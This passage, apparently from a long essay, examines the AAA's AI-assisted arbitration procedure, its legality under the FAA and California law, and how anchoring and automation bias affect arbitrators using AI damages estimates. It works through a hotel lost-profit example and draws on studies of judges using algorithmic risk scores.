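2. The parties exchange written submissions, usually at intervals of ten business days. The AI system and the human arbitrator may consider only what is in them.
3. The AI system summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check and comment on the summaries.
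4. The AI system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects to that person for bias or lack of diligence, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI system appoints another.
5. The AI system analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

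The hotel dispute would be a poor fit. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* rules out cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues for now, and the contractor will want to cross-examine the hotel's expert about the 60%.

The parties' last chance to check the work also comes just before a damages figure appears. They can correct a summary that misstates the occupancy study, but they don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the draft award uses 60% for a bad reason and the human arbitrator keeps that figure, the parties first learn of this from the final award. They can then ask only to have clerical, typographical or calculation errors corrected.

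Under these rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by an AI system, which the human arbitrator then reviews. A human arbitrator's draft records the arbitrator's own thinking. The fact that human arbitrators don't circulate their drafts is therefore a weaker reason for the AAA to withhold the AI's. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report, 2026), three lawyers at Winston & Strawn write that withholding the draft may be acceptable in simple cases but that complex ones may call for disclosing it. As a partial step, the AAA could show the parties the damages calculation and keep the rest of the draft private.

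The system's training data also matters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a press report that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past decisions to predict how a human would have ruled. If so, its damages figure may reflect what arbitrators usually award as well as what the claimant lost. A contributor to the Mealey's discussion wondered whether the system might reproduce a tendency to favour homeowners over contractors.

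The American Arbitration Association advertises 35–45% lower costs and 20–25% faster resolution. It attributes similar figures to "early results" in construction cases but doesn't say how many. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) also reports the association's claim that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That would be a 40–50% cut in time, about twice the advertised reduction. Parties who opt in may also have simpler disputes than those who don't, so part of any saving could come from the cases rather than the tool. Real savings seem likely, but their size is uncertain.

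They also depend on how thoroughly the human reviews the draft. Richman and Sabbath, two lawyers in the Mealey's discussion, note that an arbitrator who goes through all the evidence again may save little, while one who relies on the draft is more likely to miss errors. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of AI output, mainly in low-value cases, and that careful human deliberation will be left to parties with more at stake. But a small subcontractor who can't afford ordinary arbitration currently gets no deliberation from anyone. Parties who are unsure can agree at the outset that the award will only be advisory, and use it to help them settle.

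### Whether the parties can choose a machine

Some lawyers would go further and let an AI system replace the human arbitrator. *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) already allows this if both parties agree. Arbitration rests on contract, and the FAA requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Judge Richard Posner wrote that parties can stipulate almost any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", by a panel of three monkeys. They already choose unusual procedures, such as baseball arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two.

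They add that AI may decide better. In one experiment they cite, an AI system identified fake reviews correctly 86.3% of the time, compared with 54.6% for people alone and 74% for people with the system's help. The experimenters knew which reviews were fake, but no one can know how many rooms the hotel would have filled. The result still counts against defending human review purely as a way of catching errors, because the people in the experiment made the system's answers worse. The better defence is that the parties chose a person to be responsible for the decision.

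The legal argument is strong on procedure but weaker on who may decide. Posner's remark came in a case about punitive damages, and even as a joke it implies some limit on who can be an arbitrator. Broyde and Mei also rely on *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a clause barring class actions. That clause changed how claims would proceed, not whether a person would decide them. Law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the legislators of 1925 were not thinking about robot arbitrators, and that an award is questionable under the Act if no human signs off on it.

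*Concepcion* also shows why unequal bargaining is a serious objection. The customers had accepted a phone company's standard terms, and the Court enforced the clause against them. If agreeing to a machine can be a standard term too, an employer could put it in every employment contract, and a dismissed worker would discover it only when bringing a claim. The AAA expects its tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. Under its present rules, both sides opt in after a dispute has arisen, when they know what is at stake, which reduces the problem. That protection would be worth keeping for employees and consumers even if courts would enforce something weaker.

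Consent in the United States may not help the winner abroad, either. The Mealey's contributors point out that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator, so a machine-only award made there would risk annulment. American courts are less likely to interfere. David Horton, another law professor in the Bloomberg article, notes that the FAA lets them overturn an award only on narrow grounds and that they generally can't examine the reasoning. An AI-drafted award would therefore usually stand even if its estimate of damages were bad, which makes it safer for the winner but riskier for the loser.

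California's new ban on delegating decisions to AI has no exception for parties who consent. The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed only one opponent, the AAA, whose AI Arbitrator was at stake. The AI Arbitrator's legal position is still unclear because, as WilmerHale notes, the enacted text doesn't settle whether meaningful human review can cure earlier AI involvement.

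The AAA's best argument is probably that the human arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties themselves gave the preliminary decision to the AI system. This is harder to maintain because the AAA's own rules also provide that the human arbitrator will "hear and decide the case", and the first analysis of each issue looks like part of deciding it. Horton thinks a categorical ban could conflict with the FAA, so the AAA may have a fallback argument. Until a court rules, parties with a California seat who use the procedure after 1 January 2027 risk paying for an award that the loser can attack.

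The parties' consent is even less help to an arbitrator who signs the AI's draft without studying the case. Parties to an AI-led arbitration agree that an AI system will make a preliminary decision and that a human will review and validate it. An arbitrator who skips the review departs from that agreement, whatever California law turns out to allow.

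## Forming one's own figure before looking at the estimate

Even if the tool passes its tests and the parties agree to its use, the hotel's arbitrator should work out a figure from the evidence before looking at the tool's estimate. People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it. This effect, called anchoring, can occur even when they know the number means nothing. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) describe an example in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* Students added 400 to the last three digits of their phone numbers and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year. They then guessed the actual year, and their guesses correlated with their phone numbers.

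Automation bias, a separate problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check other information. It can lead an arbitrator to copy a wrong figure, or to miss something the tool didn't flag, such as guests who only postponed their stay. Distrusting the tool protects against automation bias but not necessarily against anchoring, since the students were influenced by their phone numbers even though they had no faith in them.

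### Measuring the pull

Researchers often measure the effect with an anchoring index, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) traces to work by Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995. One group sees a high number and another sees a low one. The index is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the difference between the two numbers. It is 0 if the numbers had no effect and 1 if the average answers are as far apart as the numbers.

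One example is the dice experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), which Imperatrice and colleagues adapted for an AI model. In the original study, legal professionals gave average sentences of 5.28 months after a dice total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9. The index is therefore (7.81 − 5.28) / (9 − 3), or about 0.42.

Suppose a similar pull acts on the hotel's arbitrator. The evidence still supports a lost profit of $864,000, but this time the tool says $1,800,000, and the arbitrator moves 40% of the way towards it:

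$864,000 + 0.4 × ($1,800,000 − $864,000) = $1,238,400

No evidence supports the additional $374,400. Each percentage point of occupancy is worth $14,400, so an arbitrator could justify $1,238,400 from the record only by finding that the hotel would have been 86% full. But the index describes groups, and an arbitrator who sees the tool's figure first cannot know how far that figure moved them.

### What happened when judges saw a number

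In Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), 116 federal magistrate judges set damages for a person badly injured by a delivery truck. Half of them first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the federal court minimum for such a case. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all of them denied it. They then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who never saw it. The motion moved the average about 31% of the way towards $75,000.

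The same researchers later ran many similar experiments. Each judge read a short invented case, and the researchers varied whether it mentioned a particular number.

| Judges | Number in the case | Median award without it | Median award with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 administrative law judges | $415,300, won by someone on a "court TV show" | $6,250 | $50,000 |
| 112 Canadian judges | A legal cap of between $332,236 and $367,160 | $57,500 | $85,000 |
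| 58 new New York judges | A legal cap of $750,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 71 Ohio judges | $150,000, won on television | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| 70 Ohio judges | $10 million, won on television | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

A judge could have taken some of these numbers as information. A defendant who brings up the legal maximum may seem to fear a large award, and the cap affected the Canadian judges mostly when the defendant mentioned it. That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which military judges sentenced two unrelated offenders. They gave an average of 8.52 years for manslaughter when they handled that case first, but 6.65 years when they had just given someone else about a year for a threat with an unloaded gun.

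The Ohio results also show that an index from one experiment doesn't reliably predict how many dollars a different number will add. Each television award moved the median by $250,000, which is 42% of the way to $150,000 but less than 3% of the way to $10 million. Comparing the high and low groups gives an index of only 0.05, although the high group's median was twice the low group's. Some of the researchers' other analyses found no reliable effect of the $10 million figure. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses a logarithmic version of the index, which compares ratios instead of dollar differences and gives about 0.17 for the Ohio judges.

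Telling judges to ignore a number doesn't reliably stop it from influencing them. In one experiment, some judges learned in settlement talks that the plaintiff would accept $175,000, and others that the plaintiff would refuse anything below $10 million. They read a reminder that they could not use this information at trial, but their awards still moved towards the number they had seen. In another, the researchers reminded bankruptcy judges that the Supreme Court considered a loan's original interest rate irrelevant to the new rate. Those who knew that the original rate was 21% still set a higher new rate than those who didn't. An arbitrator who resolves to treat an estimate of $1,800,000 as only a reference point is relying on the same kind of instruction.

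Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined 29 legal studies in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*. About a quarter of the 8,549 participants were legal professionals or law students. Seeing a number shifted decisions by 0.58 standard deviations on average compared with seeing none, and groups that saw high and low numbers differed by 0.91. Correcting for journals' tendency to favor striking results reduces these figures to 0.40 and 0.62. The professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

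### How much of this carries over to a real arbitration

Most of these participants read a page or so about an invented person and knew that nothing depended on their answer. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that judges may try harder in a real case, but it is not clear that realism weakens the effect. In the meta-analysis, the shift was somewhat smaller with written materials of more than 1,000 words than with shorter ones, and largest in the few studies that used audio or video, but none of these differences was statistically reliable.

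Evidence from actual cases is mixed too. Maryland judges receive a worksheet that calculates a recommended sentence, and a study found that mistakes in these worksheets influenced the sentences. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists this study as evidence of anchoring. The Maryland study closely resembles the hotel case, because the judges were using an official aid that happened to be wrong. But researchers who analysed videotapes of real juries concluded that laboratory studies had overstated the danger of the sums that lawyers propose.

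The results for arbitrators are inconsistent. The meta-analysis includes two experiments by Franck and colleagues with international arbitrators. In the first, with 98 participants, a high and a low number produced awards 1.75 standard deviations apart, one of the larger effects in the meta-analysis. In the second, the numbers shifted awards by less than 0.2 standard deviations compared with no number, too little to distinguish from no effect.

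Findings outside the law are similar. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds a large average effect, but a much weaker one, or none, when a number merely appears in the background. That exception offers little reassurance to an arbitrator, who consults the tool to compare its figure with another. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) examined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell things. Later experiments in that field had found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones.

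The hotel case also differs from most of the damages experiments because its loss can be calculated. No formula converts a lost arm into dollars, so a judge has little to base an award on except whatever numbers have been mentioned. The hotel's arbitrator can multiply rooms by nights by margin, so the tool's figure can affect the result only by changing the arbitrator's choice of inputs. A pull of 0.4 seems plausible for an arbitrator who picks a total intuitively, but is probably too high for one who decides each input separately.

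Moving towards a number is sometimes reasonable. If the tool has done well on other small hotels, its estimate carries information, and someone who only wanted the best guess should give it some weight. The problem is that people also give weight to uninformative numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* measures how well language models distinguish the two by subtracting the index for irrelevant numbers from the index for informative ones. The legal experiments suggest that people do not distinguish them very well. Legally relevant numbers shifted decisions by 0.59 standard deviations compared with seeing no number, and irrelevant ones shifted them by 0.52.

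### When the number comes from an AI system

Pathologists do something similar to the arbitrator's task when they estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained experts do this for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate for each image. They had limited time for half of the images in each round.

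The AI system improved the experts' estimates overall, but the automation bias rate was about 7%. This rate counts the occasions when an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's. The system's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier figure did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the system less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an arbitrator's confidence in a figure reached with AI help is weak evidence that the figure is sound.

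Rosbach and colleagues also discuss the weight of advice, which is measured for one person instead of two groups. It is the distance from the first answer to the final one, divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice. The arbitrator who moves from $864,000 to $1,238,400 has given the tool a weight of 0.4. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research the paper cites, and general practitioners gave an average of 0.54 to an AI system's estimates of cancer risk. A weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate.

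By that standard, the pathologists may have used the AI system quite sensibly. An arbitrator can't simply copy them, because a pathologist only needs the most accurate percentage, while an arbitrator has to reach a sum from evidence the parties have been able to answer. Giving the tool half the weight might make awards more accurate on average but still leave the arbitrator unable to explain how they arrived at the sum.

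### Weakening the pull

The simplest remedy is to write down a provisional figure before seeing the tool's. Rachlinski and colleagues, following a suggestion by Judge Mark Bennett, recommend this for sentencing guidelines. Judges would consider the facts of the case and settle on a tentative sentence before looking up the recommended range.

Two recent experiments suggest that the order matters. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made eight numerical estimates, some seeing an anchor before the background information and others seeing it afterwards. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. If $864,000 were the true loss in the hotel case, those scores would correspond to awards about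 $459,000 and $300,000 too high, so reading the evidence first would help but would leave much of the error.

*First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers' opinions more when they appeared before the reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Shopping is very different from arbitration, but like an arbitrator given an AI estimate, the shoppers could read the underlying material for themselves.

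Committing to an answer before seeing the anchor might protect people better, but neither experiment asked them to do this. The pathologists did record their own estimates first, and the AI system still influenced them considerably. However, the researchers left two weeks between the rounds to limit the effect of memory, whereas an arbitrator can keep a note of their own figure in view while reading the AI estimate.

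The note should record the total, each input and the evidence for it. Working from inputs may also reduce anchoring. In one experiment, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but not of how many grand pianos would weigh the same as the giraffe. The first estimate seems to have changed how they used pounds without changing how heavy they thought the giraffe was. If dollars work the same way, an arbitrator is safer deciding that 60% of the rooms would have filled, and calculating the dollar figure from that, than asking what sum feels right.

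A written figure also makes any later change visible. Without one, an arbitrator who ends up at $1,238,400 may sincerely believe that the evidence led there. The main drawback of writing a figure first is that people can anchor on their own numbers too. For example, people asked for the freezing point of vodka tend to start from the freezing point of water and adjust too little. An arbitrator who forgot to deduct the variable costs could become attached to $1,440,000 and dismiss a tool that was right. Arbitrators should therefore be willing to revise their first figure.

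Another remedy is to consider the opposite by listing reasons why the tool's figure could be wrong. According to one explanation of anchoring, someone who considers whether a textbook costs more than $7,163.52 thinks of expensive textbooks and still has them in mind when estimating the average price. Deliberately thinking of cheap ones should correct this. In research on used-car prices, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that considering the opposite does compensate for the effect. Bystranowski and colleagues found too few legal studies of such remedies to combine their results.

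In the hotel case, the exercise would quickly expose the error. Even if every room had been full on all 120 nights, the hotel would have earned only $1,440,000 after variable costs (12,000 room-nights at a margin of $120). The tool's $1,800,000 is therefore impossible unless the evidence on price or costs is wrong. The arbitrator should test their own provisional figure the same way, because otherwise the exercise can only catch the tool's errors.

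It is less clear that seeing a range helps. A range from $1,200,000 to $2,400,000 shows that the tool is uncertain, but it still centres on $1,800,000 and adds a higher number. The experiments with caps give some reason to worry that the upper end could raise the award. None of the New York judges awarded more than the $750,000 cap, so it did not directly constrain anyone, but those who knew about it awarded two and a half times as much as those who did not. This evidence is indirect, because a cap is not a prediction. A tested range still helps the arbitrator decide how seriously to take the estimate, but the arbitrator should look at it, as with a single number, only after writing the provisional figure.

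Seeing several estimates has had mixed results. Half of the judges in the Ohio experiment also read about three awards that had survived appeal: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for a lost leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with brain damage. Among these judges, the $10 million television award no longer raised the median, but the $150,000 one still lowered it by $250,000. The three awards also raised the median from $750,000 to $1,000,000 among judges who had seen no television award, so whoever chooses the comparisons influences the result. Ten runs of the same tool would be worse than three real awards, because they could all repeat the same error.

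Warnings and a duty to explain take even less effort, but the evidence for them is disputed. Bystranowski and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich as support for making decision-makers accountable. But the three researchers say that asking judges in that study to explain their awards did not reduce the anchoring effect, and that warnings do little. Their reading is probably safer, since they ran the experiment.

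On balance, writing down a figure first is the best remedy to start with. None of the experiments tested a judge who did this before seeing an AI estimate, so its advantage over the other remedies is unproven. But it takes almost no effort, and it is the only remedy that lets the arbitrator see how far the estimate moved them.

### When a party has already pleaded the estimate

The hotel's lawyers may run the tool themselves and claim $1,800,000. The arbitrator then can't avoid the number, which may also set the upper limit of the award. The sum a party demands is an especially strong anchor. In the meta-analysis, plaintiffs' demands shifted decisions by 0.82 standard deviations compared with no number. That was more than the average for all other kinds of anchor, although legal caps had a larger effect (0.99) in the few results available. Even an absurd demand can raise the award. In one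 mock-jury experiment, the plaintiff asked for $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion, and awards rose with the demand.

The first procedural meeting is the best time to settle when the arbitrator will see the parties' totals. Some American courts forbid lawyers to suggest a sum to the jury. The parties to an arbitration could agree to something milder, such as arguing about occupancy, price and costs in their main submissions and putting the totals in a separate annex. The arbitrator would open the annex only after writing down a provisional figure. If the tribunal has a secretary, the secretary could cover the totals instead.

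If the arbitrator has already read the claim, they should invite the contractor to give its own figure with its own inputs. Defendants often hesitate to name a sum because it can look like admitting liability, but this contractor no longer disputes liability. Research on whether a competing number weakens the first one's influence is inconclusive, and a second figure creates a temptation to split the difference. If the contractor says $500,000, the midpoint is $1,150,000, which has no more support in the evidence than $1,238,400 did.

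The arbitrator should therefore ask the hotel which inputs produce its figure. Suppose the hotel answers that the tool assumed 75% occupancy at $200 a night and never deducted the variable costs. Deducting them brings the claim down to $1,080,000. The parties then disagree only about whether the hotel would have been 60% or 75% full. That difference is worth $216,000, and the occupancy studies can help settle it. If the hotel can't explain where the $1,800,000 came from, the arbitrator has no reasoning to weigh and should decide each input from the other evidence.

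## Comparing the two figures and deciding whether to move

The arbitrator's note puts the hotel's lost profit at $864,000, and the tool estimates it at $1,800,000. The $936,000 gap shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The arbitrator therefore has a reason to check the work again, but any change has to be based on the record.

### Finding out where the gap comes from

The tool may have counted something the arbitrator left out, or used a different price or occupancy rate. It may have used data from hotels unlike this one, or be predicting an award that includes interest and costs. The arbitrator can check these possibilities one at a time.

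At the proven price and costs, even a full hotel would have earned only $1,440,000 from its rooms, so at least $360,000 of the tool's figure must be other income or a mistake.

The arbitrator rereads the statement of claim to look for other income and finds that the hotel also claimed $150,000 for lost profit on restaurant meals. The hotel's accountant explained the figure, and the contractor's lawyer cross-examined the accountant without weakening it. The arbitrator had worked from room revenue and overlooked this part of the claim. Adding it brings the loss to $1,014,000.

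This is a legitimate use of the estimate because the reason for the change would hold without the tool. A colleague who asked about the restaurant would have had the same effect. If the hotel had not claimed the restaurant profit, or had claimed it without proving it, the arbitrator would have had to stay at $864,000, however large the gap between the two figures.

That leaves $786,000 of the gap. The tool's documentation shows that its comparison hotels have 178 rooms on average. The loss in this case is $10,140 per room, so a hotel of that size would have lost about $1.8 million. The difference in size explains the rest of the gap. The arbitrator disregards all of it, because moving halfway to the tool's figure would make the contractor pay for losses on rooms this hotel doesn't have.

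A high estimate can bias the award even if each correction is sound. Someone who has just seen $1,800,000 will look for missing income, not for missing deductions. The arbitrator should also check whether the hotel saved wages while it was closed and whether some guests postponed their stay. In this case the evidence supports neither deduction.

Agreement between the figures can also be misleading, because both may leave out the same item. If the tool had returned $870,000, the arbitrator would probably have stopped there, and the award would have left out the hotel's restaurant profit. Checking the note against every item claimed before opening the tool would guard against this.

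### The argument for averaging

A statistician might object that this procedure wastes information. The arbitrator's own figure is uncertain, and another careful arbitrator might have reached $700,000 or $1,050,000 on the same evidence. Psychologists call such unwanted variation noise, and it is common in courts. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges, although the courts had assigned the cases at random.

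The review also describes a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which defendants would miss court or reoffend. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%. They trained another model only to predict the judges' decisions, and even that one did better at reducing crime than the judges. Presumably it reproduced their usual reasoning without the day-to-day variation.

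If human judgement is this noisy, perhaps the arbitrator should average the two figures, giving more weight to the more reliable one. The standard method weights each figure by one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. Suppose the standard error is $200,000 for the arbitrator's figure and $702,000 for the tool's. The tool's standard error corresponds to an 80% interval of about $900,000 to $2,700,000.

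Tool's weight = 200,000² / (200,000² + 702,000²) ≈ 0.075

Weighted average = $864,000 + 0.075 × $936,000 ≈ $934,000

This is a strong argument. If its assumptions hold, awards calculated this way would on average be closer to the true losses than the arbitrators' own figures. The improvement would be small here because the tool is imprecise. The weighted average has a standard error of about $192,000, only 4% less than the arbitrator's. If the tool were as reliable as the arbitrator, it would get half the weight, and the average would be $1,332,000.

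The method assumes that both figures estimate the same loss, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that someone knows both standard errors. The arbitrator's standard error is harder to find because the tool's makers can test the tool on held-back awards, but nobody can test this arbitrator on a few hundred hotels with known losses.

It also assumes that the errors are independent, so knowing the error in one figure wouldn't help predict the error in the other. This assumption fails if, for example, the arbitrator relied on an occupancy study that the tool also used. Correlation measures how closely the errors are connected. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together perfectly. The result is quite sensitive to these assumptions.

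| Assumption | Tool's weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors as above, independent errors | 7.5% | $934,000 |
| Arbitrator's standard error is $400,000 instead | 24.5% | $1,093,000 |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.285 | 0% | $864,000 |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.5 | −7.7% | $792,000 |

The negative weight makes sense if the tool's errors tend to go in the same direction as the arbitrator's and are much larger. A very high figure from the tool then suggests that the arbitrator's figure is also somewhat too high.

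In the hotel case, the arbitrator knows that the tool's figure is too high because it comes from larger hotels. Averaging would give that error a weight of 7.5%. It would also leave the award $80,000 below the loss the hotel has proved, because it would add only $70,000 without showing that the restaurant is a cause of the gap. A statistician would reply that the arbitrator should correct both figures before averaging them. Scaling the tool's estimate from 178 rooms to 100 brings it to about $1,011,000, so the corrected figures are nearly the same and averaging would change little. Corrected figures will seldom agree this closely in real cases, but looking for the causes of a gap will often be more useful than averaging.

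The legal objection is that damages compensate the claimant for this loss, not for the average loss of similar claimants. A formula that works well over a thousand cases may still make this contractor pay $70,000 too much, and the contractor can't recover that money from defendants in other cases who paid too little.

This reply is right but incomplete, because noise isn't part of the hotel's loss either. A contractor who pays an extra $100,000 because the arbitrator misjudged the occupancy has just as good a complaint. The parties can reduce noise by appointing three arbitrators and asking each to write down a figure before conferring.

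The parties can also put the statistical information into evidence. If new 100-room hotels nearby filled 52% of their rooms in their first four months, an expert can present those records, and the arbitrator may lower the 60%. The records then help show what this hotel would have earned, and both sides can argue about how similar the other hotels are to it. If the arbitrator instead gave the tool's total a weight of 7.5%, the parties could argue about little except the standard errors, one of which nobody can measure.

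### What judges do with algorithmic advice

It is hard to know whether real decision-makers would treat an estimate this carefully. The best evidence comes from bail and sentencing, where American judges have used risk scores for many years and researchers can often check whether a released defendant missed court or reoffended.

*Man and machine* distinguishes the accuracy of these tools from their effect on judges. A tool can be accurate but no better than a judge, and even one that predicts better may not improve the judge's decisions. The review concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A meta-analysis it cites, covering 22 observational studies, found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

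In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep many of the low-risk ones out of jail and prison. If an offender scored below a cutoff, the judge also received a recommendation against locking them up. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff with very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, although they followed it for less than half of the offenders it covered.

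The scores changed who went to jail or prison without reducing the total number. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of less reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as systematic and suggestive of other objectives, which would mean that many of them were not prediction errors.

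Bail judges have less room for other objectives. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a mid-Atlantic city where the law let bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode the tool's recommendation 18% of the time.

A judge might override a tool just because they want to release more people than it recommends. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones who received similar cases. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did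 worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones.

The remaining 10% did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for seemingly similar defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. They detained more low-risk defendants after somebody else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

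A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, judges saw a tool's score based on age and criminal history. Their decisions differed from the tool's recommendation about 30% of the time without the score and about 25% of the time with it. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions.

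The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without having to post bail. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, had the same fault when given the same information. A newer model might do better, but it still couldn't use facts that nobody gave it.

This result need not contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, because the studies tested different tools and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their comparison could not penalize a tool for being too harsh, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues penalized unnecessary cash bail. A tool could therefore rank defendants by risk better than judges do and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

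Some of the same researchers ran a larger trial in Utah, where judges decided on paper without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which the judges were generally harsher than the tool. The judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they had. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is compared with a new arrest. The worse the researchers assumed cash bail to be, the better the decisions made with the tool looked.

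Advice may also influence judges for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apart from any effect of the prediction itself. One possible reason is that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. An arbitrator might similarly feel safer with an award near a respected tool's figure, which is another reason to ask for a loss calculation instead of a suggested award.

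The effects of risk assessment may not last. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that pretrial detention in a large Texas county fell by 8.5% when the county introduced risk assessment, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

### What carries over to damages

These results can't be converted into an error rate for arbitrators, because nobody can check an award of lost profit against what a closed hotel would have earned. *Man and machine* focuses on risk scores partly because it is hard to measure whether a damages award is appropriate.

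The decisions also differ. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never present. The hotel's arbitrator has had months of evidence and two opposing experts, which provide many more facts that the tool may have missed, but also more irrelevant detail. A bail judge mostly either follows a recommendation or overrides it, whereas an arbitrator can move any part of the way towards a figure, so the number of overrides is a poor guide to how far an arbitrator would move.

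The finding that an accurate tool alone won't make decisions accurate does seem to carry over. The studies also suggest that most people overestimate their ability to spot a tool's mistakes, at least when they decide quickly and rarely learn how their cases turned out. Arbitrators get hardly any such feedback, so they have little reason to think they are better at spotting mistakes.

Assessing lost profit is also more like setting bail than sentencing, because mercy isn't a valid reason to change the estimate. The Virginia judges could defend their leniency towards young offenders as mercy, but an arbitrator who has found liability is supposed to determine what the hotel lost, and can't lower the figure because the contractor is a struggling family business.

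### Language models compared with judges

Judges do respond to sympathy, however. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which earlier researchers had used in an experiment with 31 American federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had taken part in the same experiment responded much like the model. Changing the prompts did not make the model behave more like the judges.

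A Washington Post comment excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing. Posner does not expect AI to replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture in April 2026.

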